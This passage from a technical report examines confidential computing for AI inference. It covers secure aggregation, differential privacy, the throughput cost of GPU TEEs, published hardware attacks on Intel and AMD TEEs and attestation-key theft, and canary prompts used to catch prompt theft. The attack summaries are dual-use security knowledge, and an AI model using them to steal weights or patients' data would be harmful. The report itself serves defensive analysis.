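A lost connection is also a problem, because the masks no longer cancel. If C's message never arrives, the server has 17 and −4, which add up to 13 instead of A and B's true total of 5. A and B can fix this by revealing the masks they shared with C, since $13 - 3 - 5 = 5$. But if C's message was only late, the server can then unmask it, because $-1 + 3 + 5 = 7$. Practical protocols therefore give each hospital an extra mask of its own. For each hospital, the others help the server remove either that mask or the shared ones, but never both.

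Secure aggregation also makes bad updates harder to catch. If C sent an update of 1,000, by mistake or out of malice, the server would receive a strange total but couldn't trace it to C.

A more basic problem for an AI company with a secret model is that federated learning gives every hospital a copy of the weights. Federated learning suits hospitals that own a model together or start from one that anyone can download. To keep the weights secret, the AI company would have to require each hospital to train inside a TEE, and would then be trusting hardware on the hospitals' premises.

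### Differential privacy

Neither a TEE nor secure aggregation stops the finished model from repeating a passage it memorised from a patient's notes. Differential privacy limits how much the model can reveal about any one record. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* gives the standard definition. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let $A$ be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. For every set $S$ of possible finished models,

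$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. A small $\varepsilon$ means that training would have produced much the same model without the record.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular note was in the training data, and then studies the model. Ignoring $\delta$, the insurer's confidence can rise to at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is 73% for a budget of 1, 88% for a budget of 2 and 99.97% for a budget of 8. Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits, so a model with a budget of 8 may be fairly private in practice, even though the mathematical guarantee is weak.

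The usual method limits the influence of each record and then adds noise, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains. Suppose three notes would change a weight by 4, 1 and 7, and the limit is 5. The program cuts the 7 to 5, which makes the total 10, and adds a random number, say −3, to get 7. Leaving out any one note would change the total by at most 5, which is hard to detect under noise of about that size. (Real programs limit the size of a note's whole gradient instead of each number in it.)

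The noise ruins the result for a batch of three notes but hardly matters for a batch of 100,000, so private training depends on very large batches. Private training also favours smaller models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the best model for a budget of $10^{22}$ calculations had about 100 million weights with privacy and 10 billion without.

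How much quality the hospital would lose depends heavily on the model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives scores for two small models after further training with and without differential privacy. On AG News, a model sorts news articles by topic, and on MNLI it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model and test | No privacy | Budget of 8 | Budget of 3 |
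|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, AG News | 92.6% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MNLI | 87.2% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, AG News | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, MNLI | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |

Gemma remained usable, but LLaMA's MNLI score fell much of the way towards 33%, the score expected from guessing. In both models, adding differential privacy with a budget of 8 caused most of the loss. Tightening the budget to 3 lowered scores by no more than about two further percentage points, so a hospital that accepts the method should probably choose the stricter setting.

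These budgets cover only the further training, which is enough if the patient records are used only at that stage. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with about a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. The exact loss of quality is unknown because Google has no ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that private language models with a budget of 2 exist but tend to be about five years behind ordinary ones.

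A hospital also needs to ask what counts as one record. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a study of medical images, counts each X-ray as one record. If a patient has ten X-rays in the data, a privacy budget of 1 per X-ray can amount to a budget of 10 for the patient. For clinical notes, the hospital should ask for a guarantee that covers everything about one patient, which requires more noise.

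*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that this protection is often excessive, because the noise protects records even from someone who has the weights, whereas users of a deployed model see only its answers. The objection is reasonable if the weights are certain to stay secret, but weights can leak, and a thief could then search them for patients' data indefinitely.

Differential privacy doesn't hide the notes from the people who run the training. The program has to read each note in plaintext to calculate and limit its influence on the model, so a cloud administrator could read it too. The hospital also can't tell from the finished model whether the AI company added the noise. Running the training in a TEE would help with both problems, provided the program the hospital approves adds the noise.

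## How much speed and money does confidential inference cost?

Published measurements of how much confidential computing slows inference range from under 1% to about 40%, with a few higher. The low and high figures can both be right because the slowdown depends heavily on the serving software, the length of prompts and answers, and how many requests a machine handles at once. A single figure could therefore mislead a hospital deciding whether to use confidential computing.

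Most of the figures below are losses of throughput, the number of tokens a machine produces per second across all its users. Throughput determines how many machines an AI company needs. The delay a doctor notices can change by a different amount.

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, timed large matrix multiplications on a B300, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and found that they ran at 99.8% of their ordinary speed. The hardware blocks outsiders from the GPU's memory without encrypting it, so the GPU can compute on plaintext. The slowdown comes from communication between the main processor and the GPU or among several GPUs.

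### Instructions to the GPU

Asad and Grunseid give the clearest account of these costs. They ran each test with and without protection on the same server, disks and B200 GPUs, which isolates the effect of the protection well. They have a commercial interest in confidential computing, but this is more likely to affect which results they emphasise than their measurements.

The main processor sends a GPU its instructions, such as which two matrices to multiply next. In confidential mode, these instructions travel over an encrypted channel, and sending one takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. The delay can add up because a model may need a couple of hundred instructions for each step, in which it generates one token for every request in the current batch.

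Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates a language model and sends about 181 instructions per step. Protection lengthened each step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. They then recorded the whole sequence in advance, in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, so that the processor could start it with a single instruction. With the graph, protection lengthened each step by only 4%, from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

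Real serving software often records only parts of the sequence. vLLM, a popular open-source program, breaks its recording at every attention layer and still sends about 185 instructions per step. The expected cost is

$$185 \times 12\ \text{microseconds} \approx 2.2\ \text{milliseconds}$$

In a test of a model with nine billion weights handling eight requests at a time, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The extra 2.28 milliseconds, close to the predicted amount, cut throughput by a third. Faster encryption would hardly help, because encryption used only 0.5% of the processor's time.

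Larger batches reduce the percentage slowdown. They give the GPU more work in each step without adding many instructions, so the extra time stays about the same. An extra 2.28 milliseconds would lengthen a 15-millisecond step by 15%, instead of 50%.

### Waiting for each token

After each step, the main processor has to copy the new tokens back from the GPU. Serving software normally starts the next step before this tiny copy finishes. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the scheduler, the part of the software that gives the GPU its work, so the GPU sits idle.

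Asad and Grunseid measured throughput losses of 34 to 39% for a model with eight billion weights, running on one GPU with the standard release of SGLang, another popular serving program. At the heaviest load, the GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it spent more of its time waiting.

The remedy is to give the copy to a separate worker thread so that the scheduler can carry on. In one test, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. In another, with patched software on a single GPU, the loss was under 1%. That test used a model with 72 billion weights, though, and a larger model would probably have lost less even without the patches because its steps take longer. Comparing 39% with 1% therefore exaggerates the patches' effect, but the time-per-token result shows that they remove most of the slowdown.

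Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, a seller of confidential hosting, tried a cruder fix on a B300. They changed one setting in vLLM so that the software no longer tried to overlap the copy with the next step. This recovered 57% of the throughput lost to protection. The same change slowed an unprotected server, so a company's usual settings may be wrong for a confidential one.

They also disagree with Asad and Grunseid about why vLLM slows down. In their test, they traced the loss to about six small copies per step, not to instructions to the GPU. Each copy took 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03. Rewriting the code that makes these copies hardly changed the speed until they also changed the scheduling, so the copies were probably slow mainly because they were queuing behind other transfers. The 12-microsecond rule is useful for finding wasted time, but it won't predict every server's loss.

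### Traffic between GPUs

When a company splits a model across several Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, the GPUs have to exchange encrypted partial results in every layer. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, using patched software. With 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, eight GPUs lost about 3% of their throughput and four lost 1.5%.

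Splitting the model between fewer GPUs reduces the traffic between them. The four GPUs also produced 94% as many tokens as the eight, so running two four-GPU copies of this model would usually make sense, with or without protection.

The loss was much greater for short answers. The prompts in this test were again 1,024 tokens long, and the model ran on eight GPUs:

| Length of answer | Throughput loss |
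|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

Reading a prompt makes the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once, and encryption slows this directly. Writing the answer involves much smaller exchanges, so a long answer spreads the extra time spent reading the prompt over more tokens. The overall trend is clear, but differences of a couple of percentage points mean little, because each figure in the table comes from a single run and the 2,048-token setting is the one that lost about 3% in repeated tests.

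This is bad for the hospital, because a 300-token summary is a short answer. The effect of longer notes depends on how the AI company divides the model among its GPUs. When the GPUs shared the attention calculations for each request, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, whose GPUs each handled attention for their own requests, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. An AI company that mostly summarises long records should prefer the second arrangement.

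In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) doubt that encryption causes most of the delay in these exchanges between GPUs. They work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. On Blackwell, confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange. It added almost as much, 9 to 13 microseconds, on Hopper, the previous generation, which doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs. Verma and Drean therefore blame a fixed setup delay in NVIDIA's firmware. On Blackwell, confidential mode also disables a feature that lets the switch between GPUs add up their results, so the GPUs have to do this themselves. Either way, it is best to split the model between as few GPUs as possible.

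Their tests also show how bad unadapted software can be. They ran the large model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with standard vLLM. With one request at a time, confidential mode increased the wait between tokens by 118%, so a summary that would normally take six seconds would take about 13. With 32 requests and longer prompts, the increase was 49%. In the best case, with software that NVIDIA had adapted, it was about 1%. (Training in their tests lost 18 to 32% of its throughput, generally more than Asad and Grunseid found.)

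Confidential inference makes speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up models, less attractive. The system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, which requires extra communication between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that this roughly tripled the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU, from between 21 and 26% to about 70%. An operator should test whether the technique still saves time.

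### Why other studies disagree

Several studies used older GPUs or different software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared confidential and ordinary H100 machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The researchers are at ETH Zurich, and Intel supplied hardware for their CPU tests. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested one type of Google Cloud machine in both modes. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the researchers' own H200 server, in which they changed only the protection. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the company's own results for B300s with adapted software.

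| Study | GPU | Model | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | About 26–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Several | 1.1–27.6% |

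Part of the disagreement comes from how the percentage is calculated. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the lost throughput by the lower throughput of confidential inference. Mistral's throughput fell from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, which is a loss of 15% relative to the original speed.

Schambach and colleagues report overheads of 35.0 to 62.8% and almost certainly calculated them in the same way. If speed had really fallen by 62.8%, the wait between tokens would have grown by about 170%, but the largest increase they measured was 73.9%. The table therefore gives converted figures for both studies.

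Even after conversion, the H200 losses are large. The test used a small model with 8-bit numbers on a fast GPU, with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens, so each step was short and fixed overhead took up much of it. The loss shrank as the batch grew from one request to 64, as expected if instruction overhead causes it.

The gap between the two H100 studies is harder to explain, because Llama 2 and Mistral are about the same size. The host processors came from different makers, and Chrapek and colleagues varied the batch size, whereas Wang and colleagues sent a fixed number of requests per second. Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went, so their results don't show whether a patch would have closed the gap.

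A light load can also hide the slowdown. Yin and Wang's lowest figure, 1.1%, comes from a test that sent about one request a second, so the GPU had spare capacity. The slowdown can be much larger near a server's limit. In Wang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3, throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests on the confidential server and at about 40 on the ordinary one. At 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server and 2.9 on the ordinary one. A hospital that tests the service only when few people are using it could therefore underestimate the delays at busy times.

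Confidential inference can slow a faster GPU by a larger percentage. Yin and Wang found that the same model and software lost about 10% of their speed on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, but 26% on a B300. The B300 finished its calculations sooner, while communication took about as long on both. Results from older GPUs may therefore understate the slowdown on newer ones running the same software.

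Companies that sell confidential computing or its hardware produced many of these figures, including some of the highest. They have a reason to publish low figures, which make the technology look practical. A company that knows how to tune standard software also has a reason to publish high figures for it, because they advertise the company's expertise.

### Machines and money

If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction $o$, a company with $N$ GPUs needs

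$$N \times \frac{o}{1-o}$$

more to restore its original output. For 1,000 GPUs and a loss of 3%, this is 31 instead of 30, because the extra GPUs are slower too. At 35% the difference matters much more, and the company needs 538.

*Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026), on the website of the rental company Massed Compute, lists an ordinary H100 at $2.73 an hour in October 2026. Running 1,000 of them all year would cost about $24 million. The table applies that price to losses from different studies, including some on other GPUs, so the amounts are rough.

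| Throughput loss | Example | Extra GPUs per 1,000 | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One GPU, patched software | 10 | $0.2 million |
| 3% | Eight GPUs, long answers | 31 | $0.7 million |
| 14.4% | Eight GPUs, short answers | 168 | $4.0 million |
| 17.5% | Qwen3 on one H100 | 212 | $5.1 million |
| 35% | One GPU, unpatched software | 538 | $12.9 million |

Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for services like the ones they tested. That is sensible for a company that hasn't yet tuned its software but would be wasteful for one that has reduced the overhead to 3%.

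These costs are based on a confidential GPU renting for the same price as an ordinary one. If the cloud company charges more, the effects of the higher price and the slowdown multiply. For example, a 10% higher price combined with a 3% loss of throughput raises the cost per token by 13%, since $1.10 / 0.97 \approx 1.13$. For a well-tuned service, the rental price could matter more than the slowdown. Electricity shouldn't add much, because Asad and Grunseid found that protection didn't increase a GPU's power use.

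A company could also avoid GPUs and run a small model in a TEE on an ordinary processor. Chrapek and colleagues found that this protection reduced throughput by less than 10% on a single processor. When the hardware handled only a few requests at a time, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the processor, because much of the GPU's capacity went unused. The costs were equal at a batch of 128 requests.

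Longer prompts also reduced the processor's cost advantage over the GPU. In one comparison, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% advantage into a 10% disadvantage. That makes processors a poor choice for summarising long patient records, although they may suit short tasks such as sorting messages. The tests used Llama 2, an old model. Its 70-billion-weight version was too slow on two processors to meet the study's target of one token every 200 milliseconds.

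All these slowdowns are small beside those of homomorphic encryption, for which Chrapek and colleagues cite overheads of up to 10,000 times.

### Costs outside the speed tests

Most of these tests exclude the time it takes to load the model. With vLLM's standard loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model into a confidential GPU. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights through several secure channels in parallel and opening those channels in advance. Slow loading hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters a lot when a company needs more servers during a sudden rush or has to restart one that has crashed.

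Attestation takes less time. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds to check both the processor and the GPU. They ran the checking service on the same computer and stored the necessary certificates in advance, so a check over the internet would take longer. NVIDIA notes that the operator typically runs attestation once, at startup, so it doesn't slow individual requests.

The overhead could be much higher when a model is served from several machines, a case none of the low figures above covers. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidential GPU machines exchanged data at 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. Some large services process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, and must send the KV cache between them. At those speeds, a 10-gigabyte cache would take 3.3 seconds to send instead of a quarter of a second.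 Asad and Grunseid expect this arrangement to be harder in confidential mode but didn't test it.

The speed figures also leave out the cost of engineers to install and maintain the patches. For a company with 1,000 GPUs, avoiding a 35% loss would save nearly $13 million a year, easily enough to pay for a team. A company with ten GPUs would save only about $130,000 and might reasonably rent extra GPUs to make up for the loss instead.

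## How have the hardware protections been broken?

Researchers have broken all the main TEEs in server processors, some of them several times. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX each protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects a single program or part of one. (Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.) How much an attack should worry the hospital depends mainly on whether it requires only software on the machine or physical access to the machine's memory. The most damaging attacks expose the keys that sign attestations.

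### Software attacks

Another customer of the same cloud is in a weak position to break these protections. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs typically assume that the attacker and the victim share direct access to the GPU. If a protected virtual machine has a GPU to itself, the attacker has to break into that virtual machine first.

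The hypervisor is a much better starting point for an attacker, and confidential computing is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls it. One method is to watch where in memory the protected program reads and writes. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to a study of the same name, describes a tool that does this in fine detail to TDX virtual machines. The attacker doesn't see the data itself, but the pattern of reads and writes can reveal something about it. For example, software that splits the hospital's notes into tokens looks up words in a table, and which parts of the table it reads depends on the words.

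AMD considers these techniques already known and outside what SEV-SNP promises to stop. It recommends constant-time code, which accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the data. Writing such code is practical for a short encryption routine but would be a lot of work for a complete model-serving program.

Another leak comes from the memory encryption. The ciphertext $c$ depends only on the key $k$, the memory address $a$ and the data $m$:

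$$c = E_k(a, m)$$

Storing the same data at the same address twice therefore produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program records each patient's HIV result, yes or no, at the same memory address. Someone watching that address sees only two different ciphertexts. Once they know one patient's result, they can work out all the others.

Wilke's dissertation explains that Intel's designs stop software attackers from reading or changing this ciphertext, whereas SEV-SNP stopped them only from changing it. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft used ciphertext leaks to extract a model's weights, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. AMD's newer processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor too.

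Two recent attacks on AMD processors expose protected data more directly. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, partly because AMD's fixes for an earlier attack had gaps. *Mior* (2026) targets a small secure processor that sets up SEV-SNP when the machine starts, and leaves important memory protections off while the startup checks still pass. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change the virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation.

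AMD has responded to several earlier software attacks with updates that raise a version number in the attestation, so a customer can refuse machines that lack the fix. This works well against known flaws, but Mior exploits the same internal connections as an earlier attack, Fabricked, so a customer who requires the latest version may still be exposed to the next attack.

### Physical attacks on memory

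A server's main memory is on removable modules outside the processor. BadRAM, the cheapest attack on these modules, costs about $10 according to De Meulemeester and Wilke (*BadRAM*, 2025), and the attacker needs access to a module only once. The attack makes two addresses lead to the same piece of memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't protect.

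Intel's designs already had defences against this, and AMD added a check for duplicate addresses. Battering RAM gets around such checks by creating the duplicates after the machine starts. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work, says the board costs less than 50 euros.

WireTap and TEE.fail use interposers that only observe the encrypted traffic, and work out secret keys from the repeated ciphertexts described above. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

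*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), the newest of these attacks, drops selected writes to memory. It works because the processor has no way to check whether encrypted data is current. If a program removes a doctor from a list of authorised users and that write is dropped, the old list stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. An integrity check alone wouldn't catch this, because the old list would still match its old checksum.

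| Attack | Protection attacked | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Forged attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeons; AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeons | About $1,000 | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeons; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
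| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP | Low | Forged TDX attestations; interference with protected virtual machines |

Physical access usually isn't enough on its own. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), and DDRop requires control of the server as well as the interposer (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). A repair technician would therefore need an administrator's account or an accomplice who has one.

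However, the physical part of these attacks has become easier to hide. Earlier interposers for DDR5, the current generation of server memory, needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which someone might notice. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

The underlying weakness comes from a tradeoff between the strength of the encryption and the amount of memory it can protect. Chuang and colleagues explain that SGX on personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel moved to weaker encryption to support a terabyte. The old design protected too little memory to hold a large language model, so AI companies can't realistically go back to it.

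### Stolen attestation keys

An attacker who can read one machine's memory gets only the data that passes through that machine. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 servers, that was about two of the hospital's 2,000 daily notes. A stolen attestation key is far more useful to an attacker, who then no longer needs a TEE.

Someone who has stolen a chip's signing key can forge an attestation on any computer by signing the approved measurement together with their own public key. The signature is valid and the measurement is correct, so the hospital's software encrypts the notes with the attacker's key. The attacker must also get the hospital to connect to that computer, which is easy for whoever operates the service.

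The same forgery works on the KMS that holds the weights key. The KMS receives what looks like a request from an approved TEE and returns the key in a form the attacker can decrypt. If the attacker also has a copy of the encrypted weights, one such request is enough to steal the model.

Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that was fully up to date according to Intel's checks. They could then use the key to sign SGX and TDX attestations for programs running without any protection.

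They also got past NVIDIA's GPU attestation without stealing a GPU key. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and the forged processor attestation made the combination look valid. They demonstrated this on dstack, Phala's software for running programs in TDX, with applications including a language model front end. The attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the GPU, so it should also work with processor attestations forged in other ways, such as with DDRop.

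Intel can revoke a chip's certificate once it learns that the chip's key has been stolen, but a careful thief will give no sign of having the key. Revocation also can't recover model weights that have already been stolen.

#### Taking AMD's key by software

AMD's attestation keys are supposed to survive a break-in to old firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and the hardware derives a separate secret for each firmware version by hashing the seed repeatedly. In simplified form, with $s_{255}$ as the root seed,

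$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware version 10 receives $s_{10}$. It can calculate $s_9$ and all the earlier secrets, but not $s_{11}$, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. An attacker who breaks version 10 therefore can't sign as version 11, and customers can protect themselves by requiring version 11.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from an AMD EPYC 7413, which belongs to the Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. With the seed, an attacker can forge attestations for every firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can do through remote management tools without physical access to the machine.

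AMD published a security notice about the first half of the attack, which runs unauthorised code on the secure processor. For the second half, which extracts the seed, it told the researchers that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attacker must first exploit the other, previously disclosed flaw. This is a poor answer, because each version has a separate secret to keep customers safe after someone has broken an old one. The affected startup code is also a permanent part of the chip, so AMD can't replace it with an update. A cautious hospital or AI company should refuse attestations from Milan processors.

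#### The manufacturer's own keys

Every chip's certificate depends on a root key that the manufacturer holds. Someone with that key could certify a chip that doesn't exist, and neither the hospital nor the AI company could tell. None of the attacks above obtained a root key. A government might not need to steal one if it could order the manufacturer to sign a false certificate.

Researchers have bypassed a manufacturer's signature check without its key. In 2025 Google found that AMD used an insecure hash function when checking the signatures on microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions. This flaw meant an attacker could load unapproved microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. AMD has since issued updates.

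### NVIDIA's GPUs

Much less is known about the GPU half of the system. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied confidential mode on an H100 from the outside. They found several leaks, but none that exposed a prompt or a model's weights.

Gu and colleagues identified six paths for data between the main processor and the GPU. One carries management commands from NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine to the GPU. The driver encrypts the commands but leaves details about their queue readable. A malicious host can track which commands have run, and may be able to repeat, reorder or skip some of them. On another path, large transfers take measurably longer than small ones, so an observer can infer something about their size from their timing. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue details and disguising the timing.

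The most important path for the hospital is probably CUDA, the NVIDIA software that AI programs use to send data and instructions to a GPU. Gu and colleagues listed its security as unknown because the relevant programs are closed-source.

The GPU's registers, the small storage locations that control it, were similarly hard to assess. Confidential mode hides nearly all of them from the host, but in a scan of about 4.2 million positions, 1,042 still returned a value. Most of these have no public documentation of what they do, so an outsider can't establish whether they are harmless.

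NVIDIA has published the source code of some drivers and its attestation tools, but the firmware inside the GPU is secret. The researchers had to work out how it operates from intercepted messages, patents and talks, which sometimes conflict. For instance, an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents name different components as the one that handles attestation. Few people can examine the design, so the short list of known GPU flaws is weak evidence that it is sound.

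The study also covered only one H100, because the test machine couldn't run several GPUs in confidential mode. Large models need more than one GPU. Yin and Wang note that on the newer B300 servers, the host still runs the software that manages the switch connecting the GPUs. A customer can check the attestation evidence, the GPU's mode and the state of the links as they appear from inside the virtual machine, but doesn't control that software.

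GPUs are harder to attack physically because their memory is in the same package as the chip. There is no slot for an interposer, and anyone who opens the package to probe it is likely to destroy it. But the virtual machine on the main processor handles the notes and weights before the GPU does, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks SEV-SNP or TDX can therefore get the secrets without attacking the GPU.

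### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD both say their products were never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 paper in which it stated the limits of its memory encryption, and declined to issue the usual public vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no fix either. NVIDIA excludes both physical attacks and side channels from the threats its reference design covers.

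Intel's newer Xeons have an integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter how the processor reaches its memory. The mode can't stop TEE.fail from observing ciphertext, because that attack changes nothing in memory. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption in existing processors, so they expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

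The manufacturers' position is reasonable when the attacker is working over the internet and can't put a circuit board in a server. Confidential computing makes remote attacks much harder, though software attacks such as Mior remain a danger on machines without the latest fixes.

It is much less reasonable for a hostile data-centre operator, which already controls the hypervisor and can send someone to the machine at any time, so it has everything that TEE.fail or DDRop requires. Chuang and colleagues note that manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators keep them physically secure. But many customers, including our hospital, buy them to avoid having to trust the operator.

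A state can act as a hostile operator by giving orders to the actual operator. Jang raises this concern in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* about American plans to export complete AI systems, which would put model weights in buildings where local staff or officials might help a foreign intelligence service. RAND's requirements for SL4 include a TEE with protection against physical attacks, and RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs didn't yet offer this protection. Attacks since then have shown that the main processors don't either.

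### Proving where a machine is

If the hardware can't resist an attacker with physical access, a customer can still ask who has that access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that an interposer has to be installed on the machine itself, so a tightly guarded data centre gives real protection. But an ordinary attestation identifies only the chip and its software, not the building, so a key stolen from a server in someone's garage looks as valid as one from a guarded facility.

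Several proposals are meant to supply the missing information. *TEE Anchor* would have organisations vouch for particular machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would provide assurance that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre. Intel says platform owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control, which would show customers who is responsible for guarding each machine. A stricter option is to give secrets only to chips on a fixed list. Chuang and colleagues say that some blockchain services used to let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere, but are now adopting location checks and such lists.

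A list of approved chips stops an attacker who buys a second-hand server and extracts its key at home, because the server's chip isn't on the list. It doesn't help if the stolen key came from a listed machine.

The customer's software must also be sure it is talking to the listed machine. Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a study of a common way to combine attestation with an encrypted web connection. An attacker could redirect the connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

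A perfect proof of location would show the hospital which company guards the server, but the hospital would still have to trust that company. If the company is the cloud provider, the hospital is again relying on one of the parties it wanted to exclude. It is still better off than with an ordinary server, because a dishonest administrator who can't enter the building can't install an interposer. But only locks, cameras and contracts protect the hospital against the cloud company as a whole, or against a government that can give the company orders.

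## What do breaches and audits of live services show?

Researchers needed interposers and deep knowledge of firmware to break TEEs, but the intruders who got into AI services in the autumn of 2026 mostly used easier methods. One used a control function with no password, and another used a key that an AI coding agent had published by mistake. Two of the breached services sold inference in TEEs.

### Two million baited prompts

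A hospital normally can't tell whether a stranger has read its prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a way to find out by planting fake secrets in prompts. Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, sent about two million such prompts. They went to widely used AI services between July and November, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

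The secrets included web links and login keys for AWS. The keys worked but opened empty accounts that recorded every action. Each secret was in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. Moore could then look up the model, the privacy setting and the companies that had handled the prompt. Anthropic's plan to plant fake model weights relied on the same idea.

A login with a stolen AWS key is better evidence of misuse than an opened link. Logging in to someone else's account is deliberate, whereas some AI services open links automatically, to fetch a page for the model or to scan it for malware.

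Moore also traced the prompts' routes, because a request often passes through several companies before it reaches a model. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own internet address. Moore sent malformed requests to learn more, since each company on the route wrapped the next one's error message in its own. Moore traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

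### Three breached providers

Moore found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers. None knew until researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos hasn't named them.

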